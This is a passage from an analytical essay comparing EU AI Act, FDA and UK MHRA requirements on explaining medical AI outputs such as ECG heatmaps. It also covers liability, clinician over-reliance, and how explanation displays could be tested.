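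*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law, so that manufacturers can follow one set of rules. Medical devices got no comparable exemption, but the Commission may limit AI Act duties that duplicate those in device law. A commentary on the legal website Mondaq, written before the final text appeared, predicted that device manufacturers would remain subject to both laws. Until the Commission uses its power, they have to plan to comply with both.

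In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform that would amend the EU's device regulations and move them from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules under the relevant product law. If Parliament and the member states accepted this change, Articles 11, 12, 17 and 18 would no longer directly bind medical device manufacturers. Device law would still require a technical file and a quality management system, and it has its own retention periods. The automatic log is the record most at risk, because device law contains no general duty to keep one.

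## What the law says clinicians must be able to understand

An output is reviewable if the person using it can examine its basis well enough to accept or reject it. The clinician has to review the output for a particular patient before deciding on treatment, whereas an audit covers how the manufacturer built and tested the device, and an outsider may carry it out years later.

A device that reports only "suspected weak ventricle" can pass an audit but gives the doctor nothing to review. A simple program might estimate the stroke risk of someone with atrial fibrillation by adding up points for age, high blood pressure and previous strokes. A doctor can check the result by redoing the sum on paper, but the program could fail an audit if the developer kept no record of testing it.

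In the United States, some software is exempt from device regulation partly because clinicians can review it. The EU has no such exemption, but its AI Act requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to help users interpret the output.

### When US law exempts software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies for this exclusion only if it meets all four conditions below. The summary follows the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

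| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Input | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an ECG machine |
| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines |
| Recommendation | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease |
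| Review | Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it |

Software that advises patients fails the recommendation condition and remains a device. The US health secretary can also bring exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Exempt software doesn't need FDA authorisation, so the clinician's own review partly takes the place of the agency's.

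### Why an explanation cannot exempt an ECG network

The FDA counts an ECG waveform, and the QRS complex within it, as a pattern. Software therefore fails the input condition if it measures these patterns or uses them to detect an abnormal rhythm or a structural problem in the heart. No explanation can make such software exempt, because exempt software must meet all four conditions.

The FDA would regulate a program as a device even if it were interpretable by design, printed every interval it measured and showed the formula it used, so that a cardiologist could repeat the calculation with a ruler. The agency's guidance includes several heart-related examples.

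| What the software does | Does the FDA treat it as a device? |
|---|---|
| Detects atrial fibrillation in a waveform from an FDA-cleared ECG device | Yes, because it analyses a pattern and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Uses five successive intervals between heartbeats to flag a possible irregular rhythm and recommend more tests | Yes, because a series of intervals is also a pattern |
| Uses ST-segment changes in an ECG report, together with blood tests, to identify a possible heart attack | Yes, because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
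| Uses a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation to rank treatment options | No, if clinicians can review the basis and the other conditions hold |

The FDA regulates the software in the heart attack example partly because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review a recommendation. The agency links this to the greater risk of over-reliance in urgent situations. The software does not read the trace, so its input is not a reason to regulate it.

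The example about ranking treatments shows a limit of the review condition. The FDA generally accepts a regulated device's results as medical information if people use the device as labelled. A treatment program could therefore start from an ECG network's finding of atrial fibrillation. The doctor could check that the suggested drugs matched the guidelines but might have no explanation of the finding. If one product both reads the ECG and suggests treatments, the FDA regulates the part that reads the ECG.

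### What clinicians need for a review

For software that meets the other conditions, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose and its intended users and patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works and how the developers validated it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
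- relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

Most of this information describes the software in general. The agency adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to criteria in a guideline. Developers may use a different approach if it still allows an independent review, and some may need to test it with users. Developers should supply this background even if the algorithm is a trade secret.

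The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information. It recommends putting the most important points first and making further detail available. Several interviewed clinicians similarly suggested providing explanations on demand.

One example that passes is a program for patients with chronic lung disease. It uses each patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options, such as an office visit or a breathing test. The clinician can see both inputs, a comparison with similar patients, and a warning if several days of step data are missing.

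In an FDA example that fails this requirement, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and describe its purpose, users and patients. But they do not adequately disclose which information it takes from the medical record, give details on whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or identify the main variables behind a recommendation. The FDA concludes that a clinician could not independently review the software's advice, so the software is a device.

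SHAP could supply a list of the main variables, but such a list helps only if it reflects what the algorithm used, and the guidance contains no test for this. The lack of a test matters little for the lung program, which has two inputs, but much more for software that draws on a whole medical record.

Even if Congress removed the input condition, a heatmap alone would not make an ECG network reviewable. The FDA wants recommendations to be based on information whose meaning the intended user can independently understand, and a clinician cannot tell what a highlighted patch on a normal-looking ECG means.

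### What changed in 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on all four conditions in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had held back innovation by adding requirements with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. On 29 January it issued a corrected version, which removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of recommendations. The urgency of a decision now counts against software mainly under the review condition.

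In 2022 the FDA treated a single specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, as a reason to regulate software. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, it does not intend to enforce them for a program that estimates the risk of a future heart problem from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It still intends to regulate the same program if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

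Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls them more than minor and says it was unusual for the FDA not to ask for public comment first. The revision makes little difference for ECG networks, because Congress wrote the input condition into the statute and the FDA can't remove it through guidance.

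The boundary is less clear for language models, many of which work from written notes instead of signals. The FDA's examples include software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results for a clinician to review and finalise, which a language model could do. But Covington (2026) points out that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI leaves open when such a function would count as a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the agency to exclude any tool outside the statutory definition.

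To meet the review condition as the FDA recommends, the developer of a language model would have to identify the patient information and sources behind each suggestion and describe how it validated the model; a persuasive written rationale would not be enough.

### Interpreting an output under the AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover what users must be able to understand. They will apply to high-risk medical devices from August 2028. Article 13 requires manufacturers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation or professional using the system, usually a hospital or medical practice. Much of this duty concerns the instructions for use. The examples below are for an invented device that detects a weak ventricle.

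| What the instructions must cover | Example |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose | Routine ECGs from adults, not emergency diagnosis |
| Its accuracy and the known circumstances that create risks | The share of cases it finds, and a warning about patients with pacemakers |
| Its performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Separate results for women and men |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of disease |
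| Its technical ability to provide information that helps explain the output, where applicable | What the heatmap colours represent |

A doctor could interpret this device's warning by knowing how many flagged patients turn out to have a weak ventricle and that a noisy recording makes the result unreliable. The doctor would not need a heatmap or an explanation of why the network flagged a particular patient.

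Article 14 covers human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the manufacturer must enable the people overseeing a system, usually clinicians in the case of a diagnostic device, to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it is working badly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

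Article 14 gives the "interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account in interpretation. A heatmap could be such a tool, but the wording does not require manufacturers to add one.

The manufacturer can meet its duty to allow an override without giving clinicians any way to know when to use it. This is most likely for findings such as a weak ventricle, which a cardiologist can't check by reading the trace.

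### Whether every medical AI system must explain itself

Researchers sometimes overstate the AI Act by describing it as a general requirement for explainable medical AI. Bergomi and colleagues, for example, write that any AI system used in clinical practice will have to explain its reasoning to users.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A medical device that doesn't need assessment by a notified body is not high-risk unless the Act lists its use separately. Hospitals also use AI tools for tasks such as drafting letters, and these tools may be neither medical devices nor high-risk.

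Even for a high-risk device, Article 13 concerns the interpretation of outputs. The instructions must describe a system's ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that not every system must have that ability. A manufacturer might therefore comply without explaining individual outputs, as with the documentation duties.

A better argument for requiring explanations in some cases is that Article 13 sets a result manufacturers must achieve. A device falls short if its users can't interpret the output, even if it comes with a long manual. Suppose an intensive care system produces only a risk score, and doctors can't tell whether a rise reflects a sicker patient or a loose sensor. The manufacturer might have to show which measurements raised the score. This argument depends on what each device's users need, so it doesn't support requiring explanations for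 all medical AI.

The Commission's proposal to move medical devices to another part of the Act would weaken even this argument, because Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it does not cover most medical devices. The right applies only when a deployer makes a decision about a person based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

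Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk uses of AI listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most high-risk medical devices are classified that way through the product laws listed in Annex I. A patient whose ECG device missed a weak ventricle therefore can't normally use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

The right may reach several other uses of AI in health:

- deciding, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for healthcare services
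- assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance
- classifying emergency calls or setting priorities for sending an ambulance
- triaging patients in emergency care.

The Copenhagen system that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest would probably fall under the entry on emergency calls. Some triage software could also be both a medical device and a listed system, in which case Article 86 could apply to it.

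Where the right applies, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. For instance, an ambulance service might say that the software gave a call low priority, that a dispatcher agreed, and that both relied on the caller's report of normal breathing. The service would not have to produce a heatmap or describe the network's parameters.

EU data protection law gives people a separate right to information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. Doctors usually make the final decision about treatment, so this right will often not apply either.

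### One hospital system compared with the Act

*The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares what people needed from a system under development with what the Act requires. The system helps staff decide which patients can leave an intensive care unit when the unit runs out of beds. A neural network uses each patient's vital signs from the past 24 hours, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, to predict how much longer the patient will need to stay and the risks of death and readmission. The system does not recommend which patients to move.

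Two of the five researchers worked for the company building the system. Two others, one of them a former appeal court judge, came from a Swedish research institute. The fifth, a professor at the lead author's university, acted as an external auditor. The team held a workshop with clinicians and machine learning researchers, interviewed clinicians and followed one on a ward round. They also worked out which articles of the Act applied and who had to comply with them, then combined the two analyses.

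| Need | Related duty | What explanations could add |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians want to understand a prediction | Article 13 | A heatmap of the five measurements that affected it most |
| Clinicians want to rely on the system only when it is right | Articles 9 and 14, on risk management and oversight | A way to question a prediction that conflicts with their own judgement |
| Patients need fair decisions | Article 27, on assessing effects on fundamental rights | Information for the hospital's assessment |

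The researchers also found gaps in the Act, which places duties on manufacturers and hospitals but does not start from clinicians' needs. It names no explanation method and sets no threshold for how certain a prediction must be. Neither the Act nor the usual approach in explainable AI research gives patients a say in how the system works. Like Ghassemi and colleagues, the researchers accept that an explanation can't show whether a prediction is right.

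The matches rest on legal and technical argument. The team did not test whether the heatmap improved decisions about beds or report how many clinicians took part. The developers expect to retrain the network and perhaps change its design, so they wanted explanation methods that would still work afterwards. This choice affects reviewability because an explanation would remain available, though its content could change.

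The system's legal classification is also open to dispute. The team was unsure whether the system was a medical device but decided that it would not need a notified body either way. They instead classified it as high-risk under Annex III because it could affect access to healthcare. However, EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that does need a notified body. A hospital might also argue that moving a patient to another ward is a clinical decision, not a decision about eligibility for a public service.

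If the team is right, a patient moved out of intensive care might be able to demand an explanation under Article 86, though the paper does not discuss this. If the system is high-risk only as a medical device, the patient would have no such right. In the United States, the software would probably fail the input condition, because the FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern.

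### Who answers for a mistake

Groups representing US doctors and hospitals told the FDA in October 2026 that developers should be accountable for generative AI devices (Vaidya). The American Hospital Association submitted its recommendations on 19 October (AHA, 2026).

Responsibility to a regulator differs from liability to an injured patient, which US courts decide largely under state law. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, published a liability framework later that month. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who pays if a patient sues. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that increasingly sophisticated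 AI is making it less clear what counts as negligence.

Doctors have an interest in limiting their own liability, but their argument for doing so is strongest when they can't practically check an AI system's output. Negligence generally depends on whether someone took reasonable care. If a system reports atrial fibrillation and the ECG shows clear P waves, a court could reasonably ask why the doctor didn't look. If a system fails to flag a weak ventricle in an ECG that looks normal, the doctor has nothing on the trace to check and can't order a scan for everyone. The developer, which knows how often the system misses such cases, is in a better position to prevent the harm or warn about it.

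Adding an explanation could shift some of the blame back to the doctor. A developer might argue that a careful doctor would have noticed that its heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the trace. That argument would be unfair if the heatmap was unfaithful, or if no doctor could have known which part was wrong. Hummel and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations could reduce the risk of lawsuits but create a new risk if developers implement them badly.

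The consequences could be greatest for software that is exempt from US device regulation. The FDA has not authorised this software, and the exemption assumes that clinicians can review its recommendations for themselves. If a recommendation harms a patient, the developer can cite that assumption in its defence. The doctor's best answer may be that the software did not disclose its inputs, its evidence or the main reasons for its advice. If so, it may not have qualified for the exemption.

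## Where the three sets of requirements conflict

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, brought clinicians, regulators and data scientists together for four workshops on explaining medical AI. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the participants responded to three models that predicted whether a patient was at high risk of a heart attack.

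### The UK workshops

Each model used 22 facts from a patient's medical record, such as age, smoking and earlier illnesses. The data scientists developed the models with 10,000 synthetic patient records, which imitate patterns in real data from general practice.

| Model | High-risk patients found | Low-risk patients correctly cleared | High-risk labels that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
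| Logistic regression | 78% | 85% | 46% | 0.90 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 83% | 97% | 83% | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 75% | 85% | 43% | 0.80 |

The neural network was the hardest of the three models to understand and had the lowest AUC, so choosing a simpler model did not mean giving up accuracy. That tradeoff is harder to avoid with ECGs, because someone has to decide what to measure before a simple model can be used.

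For each model, the participants saw a global explanation that ranked the most influential facts. For the neural network, they also saw LIME charts for two patients, and for the random forest, they saw a counterfactual chart of what would move a patient from high to low risk.

Regulators found the rankings most useful. A history of angina ranked first in the logistic regression and the neural network, but age ranked first in the random forest. The logistic regression ranked living in north-east England fifth, which might reflect real differences in health or a quirk of the data. The regulators concluded that developers should compare several models before choosing one, and prefer a simple model if it performs about as well. They showed little interest in why a model had classified a particular patient as it did, but they were concerned about whether clinicians could use such explanations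 safely.

The clinicians wanted to know how well a model performed overall and whether a regulator had approved it. Before first using it, they also wanted a short briefing on the data and clinical factors behind it. Explanations of individual predictions increased their trust, particularly when the reasons matched their own knowledge. The data scientists had thought the LIME charts simple, but the clinicians found them slow to read. The original counterfactual chart overwhelmed the clinicians. A simplified version was easier, but it still included changes that no doctor could make, such as reducing the patient's age.

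The two LIME charts worried both groups. The neural network was 97% confident about each patient but wrong about one. The chart for that patient listed an age over 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a past stroke, all sensible reasons to expect a heart attack.

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a summary of a later workshop on explanations and not a formal policy, similarly describes global explanations as useful to regulators and local ones as more relevant to clinicians. But the briefing that clinicians asked for in the first workshops is also a kind of global explanation.

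### Eight clinicians and ten patients

The researchers then ran a pilot with eight practising clinicians who had not attended the workshops. Each assessed ten synthetic patients, first from the record alone and then with the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. Five patients were high-risk and five low-risk, and the network was right about four in each group.

Working alone, most of the clinicians correctly identified all five high-risk patients but only one of the low-risk ones. The majority therefore disagreed with the network about six patients. After seeing the network's output, the clinicians switched to its answer for five of the six.

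The network was right in only four of the six, so at least one of the five moves must have been a mistake. Alattal and colleagues report one mistake, apparently a high-risk patient whom the network had labelled low-risk. If that count is correct, the majority was right about six patients before seeing the network's output and nine afterwards, while the network alone was right about eight.

All the clinicians said the explanations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. The regulators saw the wrong move as a sign of over-reliance, so the same behaviour that improved the overall score could also count as a safety problem.

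The pilot can't show how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw the network's predictions without them. It was also very small, and the choice of patients made the network look more accurate than it did in the full test. Four of the network's five high-risk labels were right in the pilot, compared with 43% in the full test. The clinicians had only written records covering a limited period, and the regulators pointed out that some patients labelled low-risk might have had a heart attack after that period.

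### Needs that change with the occasion

Dividing people into clinicians, researchers and regulators doesn't show when they need an explanation or what they need it for. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) matches people with both, and the table below adapts part of its scheme to medicine.

| Person and occasion | When | Purpose | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
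| Regulator approving a system | Before use | Confidence and compliance with rules | Global |
| Company putting it into service | Before use | Confidence, compliance and improvement | Global |
| Doctor making a decision | During the decision | Confidence, control and the chance to challenge the output | Local for the output, global for the model |
| Patient affected by the decision | During the decision | The chance to challenge it | Local |
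| Investigator after an accident | Afterwards | Clarity, compliance and improvement | Both |

The same person can belong in different rows of the scheme at different times. A doctor who needs a quick reason during a night shift may want the full record a month later, when a colleague asks why the hospital missed a heart attack. A regulator who was not interested in explanations of individual predictions during approval will need one if a patient dies. McDermid and colleagues based the scheme on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for studies to test it. It has no row for an outside researcher trying to reproduce a result.

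McDermid and colleagues' main example shows that an explanation can be useful for one decision and not for another. Two neural networks predicted whether an intensive care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. An attribution method called DeepLIFT showed that the first gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, while the second gave more weight to age and gender. A regulator choosing between the networks should know this, although McDermid and colleagues warn that ignoring such characteristics does not make a model fair. A doctor deciding whether to take a patient off a ventilator in the next hour would gain little from the comparison.

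Patients' preferences also depend on the question they are asked. Hekler and Buettner cite surveys in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy. But when members of UK citizens' juries had to choose between the two for healthcare, 86% to 92% chose accuracy.

### A short display or a complete record

Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, and a neural network estimates an 87% probability of ischaemia from her ECG. Her ST segment is raised by 0.1 mV in leads V2 and V3, less than the usual threshold of 0.15 mV for women. The doctor has minutes to decide whether to call the team that opens blocked arteries.

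The doctor needs to see the probability, the relevant part of the trace and any warning about the quality of the recording. A researcher who later questions the alert needs every attribution score and the settings that produced it. An auditor needs the software version and evidence from thousands of other patients, which an explanation of a single alert cannot provide.

Heatmaps take up little space, so a hospital could store every one in full and still show the doctor very little. A standard ECG has 30,000 voltages, so its heatmap has 30,000 scores. At four bytes each, the scores take up 120 kilobytes. A hospital that recorded 100,000 ECGs a year would need about 12 gigabytes for each year's heatmaps.

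Keeping everything creates a different problem, because the doctor acts on what is on the screen while an investigator reads the full record. If the record shows that much of the score came from a noisy lead but the screen did not, the investigator could blame the doctor for missing something the doctor never saw. The record should therefore include the screen as it appeared to the doctor.

Making a heatmap readable also removes information. Jang and Jo average the scores over blocks of 25 samples. At 250 samples per second, each block lasts 100 ms, about the length of a QRS complex, but a block can straddle two parts of the heartbeat. Suppose one covers the last 40 ms of the woman's QRS complex (10 samples) and the first 60 ms of her ST segment (15 samples). The scores below are invented.

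| Where the network found its evidence | Average score in the QRS part | Average score in the ST part | Average for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the ST segment | 0.10 | 0.60 | (10 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.60) / 25 = 0.40 |
| Mainly the QRS complex | 0.85 | 0.10 | (10 × 0.85 + 15 × 0.10) / 25 = 0.40 |

The block gets the same colour whether the heatmap points to the textbook region for ischaemia or to the wave before it, so the doctor can't tell which it is, even if the difference is obvious in the original scores.

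Blocks of five samples would separate the two regions, but on a standard printout each would be half a millimetre wide, with 500 of them in every lead. Averaging over each wave instead of each tenth of a second would give the doctor one colour for the QRS complex and another for the ST segment. However, the software would have to find where each wave ends, which is difficult when ischaemia has distorted the trace. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the original scores, but a doctor reading the display cannot.

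### Familiar signs or new ones

The woman's ST segment is below the threshold, so the display can't truthfully cite the accepted criterion. Suppose the network responded mainly to a slight change in the shape of her T waves, which was common among patients with blocked arteries in its training data. The doctor would prefer a sign with an agreed meaning. A researcher might be interested in the T-wave change because it is new, and a regulator would want proof that alerts like this one are reliable.

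Hekler and Buettner find a similar conflict in the Zurich study of intensive care, which involved 112 clinicians and developers. The developers wanted to discover new patterns and treated the training data as the source of truth. The clinicians relied on established knowledge and prioritized the individual patient's circumstances.

The UK pilot shows how hard it is to settle this with a general rule. The network correctly classified three low-risk patients whom clinicians had wrongly considered high-risk. Its explanations highlighted that the patient had no history of angina or, in one case, of several related conditions, while many of the clinicians had worried about slightly raised cholesterol, erectile dysfunction or a past stroke. But when the network wrongly classified a high-risk patient as low-risk, its explanation also highlighted the absence of angina and other conditions.

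So the same kind of reason came with three right answers and one wrong one. The developers would have lost three useful corrections if they had allowed only reasons that the clinicians already used, but the clinicians would have accepted the mistake if they had trusted the new kind of reason every time.

The regulators in the workshops thought such differences could make a model a useful second opinion if someone tested it rigorously. For the woman with chest pain, the display could show the ST measurement and mark it as below the threshold. It could add that the network also responded to the T waves and that this is not an accepted sign. It could also show how many patients with similar alerts had a blocked artery.

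This takes longer to read than "raised ST segment". But a display that mentioned only the familiar sign would misrepresent the reason for the alert. The doctor might dismiss the alert because the ST segment was only slightly raised, without knowing that the network had relied mainly on something else.

### An approved method or a better one

Suppose the manufacturer launched the device with one heatmap method, and two years later researchers published a correction such as SIGN, which puts more of the colour where doctors following guidelines would look. Researchers would want to adopt it immediately. A regulator would want the device to keep producing the explanations the manufacturer had tested, and doctors would be used to the old colours.

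Research software can make methods easy to swap while keeping the settings of each run fixed, as ExECG does. But a device in an emergency department has to show one explanation, and a doctor may act on it.

If the manufacturer switched methods, the woman's stored ECG could have one heatmap in March and another in June, although the recording, the network and the 87% were all the same. A doctor comparing a new ECG with the old one might mistake the change in colour for a change in her heart. To prevent this, the display should name the version of the method.

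The groups may also disagree about whether the new method is better, because a heatmap that clinicians find more plausible is not necessarily more faithful to the model. A manufacturer could include the switch in a change plan agreed with the regulator in advance. The plan would have to set out the criteria the new method must meet, for example that it finds planted artefacts more often and does not lead doctors to accept more wrong alerts.

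UK manufacturers do not yet have clear guidance on change plans. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), published after the agency worked with seven AI products, recommends such guidance.

Making an explanation method repeatable can also hide its instability. LIME alters the patient's data at random and can rank the features differently each time, so Alattal and colleagues ran it 20 times for each patient in the workshops. A manufacturer could instead fix the random seed. An auditor would then get the same explanation on every run, but neither the auditor nor the doctor would know that another seed might have produced a different one. Showing the range across several runs would be more honest but harder to read.

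### Openness, privacy and trade secrets

If the woman turns out not to have a blocked artery, a researcher may want to know why the network raised a false alarm. The researcher would need her ECG, the network and the explanation software, but the hospital has a duty to protect her ECG and the manufacturer has a commercial reason to protect the network.

Jang and Jo avoided this privacy problem by using public ECGs, but a false alarm in a hospital involves a particular patient's ECG. An unusual ECG is more useful to researchers, but it may also be easier to trace to the patient.

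Synthetic patients are a partial solution. They let Alattal and colleagues show clinicians ten full medical histories without exposing anyone's private information. But a synthetic version of the woman's ECG might lack the feature that triggered the alarm.

According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), UK device regulations do not specify whether or how manufacturers may use synthetic data as evidence of compliance. In one of the pilot's projects, a language model generated 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, and the evaluation used human reviewers and automated methods. The agency was concerned that a language model evaluating another's output may reinforce the same errors instead of detecting them.

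Some explanations themselves disclose data. A doctor might find it natural to compare the woman's ECG with the most similar recording from an earlier patient, or with the training cases that most influenced the network. These comparisons would show one patient's data to another patient's doctor and reveal part of the manufacturer's training set. McDermid and colleagues consider influential training cases more useful for improving a model than for explaining its outputs directly.

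Trade secrets cause less trouble for regulators than for researchers. A manufacturer can give a regulator confidential files, but an outside researcher can't reproduce a result from files that only the regulator has seen. As a compromise, an independent laboratory could examine the network under a confidentiality agreement and publish its tests and overall results. The public would learn whether the explanations had passed, but other researchers would still have to trust the laboratory.

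### One stored explanation with several views

One proposed remedy is to store a single detailed explanation and show each group a different view of it. Participants in the MHRA's workshop on explanations strongly supported a summary that lets users "drill down" for more detail. They discussed OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments and combines charts, a step-by-step account of each recommendation and a written statement of how the system works.

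For the woman with chest pain, the first screen might show the probability, the measured ST segment and the warning about the T waves. The doctor could open the coloured trace if there was time. Researchers with permission would receive the original scores, and an investigator would receive the scores, the software log and a copy of the screen. All of them could confirm they were discussing the same alert.

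A regulator could also use these records to build a global explanation. For example, the manufacturer could collect a month of explanations and compare how much of the colour fell in the ST segment for correct and false alarms. The manufacturer would also have to store explanations for patients without an alert, or the comparison would leave out every case of ischaemia that the network missed.

Separate views give each group the amount of detail it needs, but they don't correct a faulty explanation. If an explanation were biased toward tall waves, for example, the bias would appear in the doctor's summary, the researcher's file and the regulator's monthly totals.

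Doctors may also be too busy to open the detailed view when they most need it. In another MHRA project, real-time monitoring of an AI system showed a pattern of over-reliance at one of two hospital sites. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience contributed. Important warnings, such as those about a poor recording or an unaccepted sign, should therefore appear on the first screen.

### Designing the display with clinicians

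Another remedy is for clinicians and developers to design explanations together. Hekler and Buettner recommend teams that combine clinical, technical and regulatory knowledge from the start of a project. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a Norwegian project for 18 months as its developers learned what three hospital clinicians needed.

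The system estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a condition that affects movement, from a three-minute video. The developers had already tried standard explanation methods without satisfying the clinicians. When the developers asked what they wanted instead, the clinicians struggled to answer because they had never used the system. The team then tested the risk score in the clinic without an explanation. To limit any effect on care, the team showed clinicians the score only after they had decided what to do next.

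The score for the first infant matched the clinicians' opinion and prompted little discussion. The second infant slightly worried the clinicians, but the system gave a risk of only 1%. One of them asked to see what the system had detected in the video. The developers also watched clinicians who disagreed with each other replay the same ten seconds until they agreed.

This gave the developers the idea for a simple graph of the risk the system predicted for each five-second section of the video. Clinicians could replay the sections with high scores and judge the infant's movements for themselves. They preferred the graph to a technical account of the network. It also avoided one problem with heatmaps, because it showed the system's own predictions instead of a separate method's estimate of what had influenced them.

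The eighth infant was the hardest case, because the system gave a 76% risk and the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. One of them said, "My first thought is: what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely. Sporsem and colleagues don't report whether the system was right, so the extra attention may have helped the child or may have been a response to a false alarm.

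The graph showed when the risk was high but not why. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may find a sign in a highlighted section, assume that the system used it too, and trust the system too much. They also found that replaying the video took extra time, which may be acceptable at a screening appointment but not for the woman in the emergency department.

An ECG version could show a separate risk score for each heartbeat, or for several recordings made over an hour. The doctor could then see whether the 87% came from one distorted beat or from a consistent change. This display would need to be tested separately, because a network trained on whole recordings may give unreliable scores for single beats.

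The Norwegian study involved only nine infants and examined whether clinicians trusted and used the system, not whether they made better decisions. Two of the paper's authors were also informants in the study, and the university, the hospital and one author may profit from the system. The development team included AI specialists but no regulators, so the graph addressed the clinicians' needs rather than all three sets of requirements.

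### Testing the display itself

Designers also need to find out how a display affects people's decisions, but many research projects never get that far. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of neural networks that analyse recordings of patients' voices to detect conditions such as Parkinson's disease and depression. None of the studies asked clinicians, regulators or other relevant groups to evaluate the explanations. Most relied on the researchers' own interpretation, with few numerical checks.

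Explanations of voice analysis are often harder to follow than explanations of ECG analysis, which can be marked on a trace clinicians already know. Many voice networks work from a spectrogram, which shows how strong a sound is at each frequency over time. Speech therapists learn to read spectrograms, but many other clinicians do not. Even a trained reader may struggle to connect a highlighted patch with something audible, such as a tremor on one syllable.

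High accuracy does not solve this. Shaikh and colleagues, whose study is in the review by Ebraheem and colleagues, reported 97.1% accuracy in classifying voice disorders, but their saliency maps emphasised quiet, high-frequency sounds and showed no consistent pattern. Clinicians, researchers and regulators would all have trouble using such a result. The review may not include the best recent work, because its search ended in February 2025 and Ebraheem and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in how they selected studies.

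A test of the ischaemia display would need some wrong alerts and a comparison group that saw the alerts without explanations. The researchers should also time each decision. They could add a third group to compare two versions of the display, such as a heatmap averaged over 100 ms and one averaged over each wave.

Such a test has to be much larger than the UK pilot, which had 16 readings of wrong predictions, two from each of eight clinicians. Suppose doctors accept 40% of wrong alerts when they see no explanation, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55% when they see one. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 170 readings of wrong alerts in each group. They would need more if each doctor read several ECGs, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

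Passing the test once would not be enough, because a doctor who rejects a wrong alert in the first week might accept the same alert a year later. The MHRA's 2026 findings include a warning that users may examine an AI system's outputs less carefully as it proves reliable. According to the agency's report on its earlier pilot, usability standards do not fully address over-reliance caused by explanations. A manufacturer could repeat the test every year with doctors who use the device regularly, but it would have to use stored ECGs, because inserting false alerts into an emergency department's normal work could put patients at risk.
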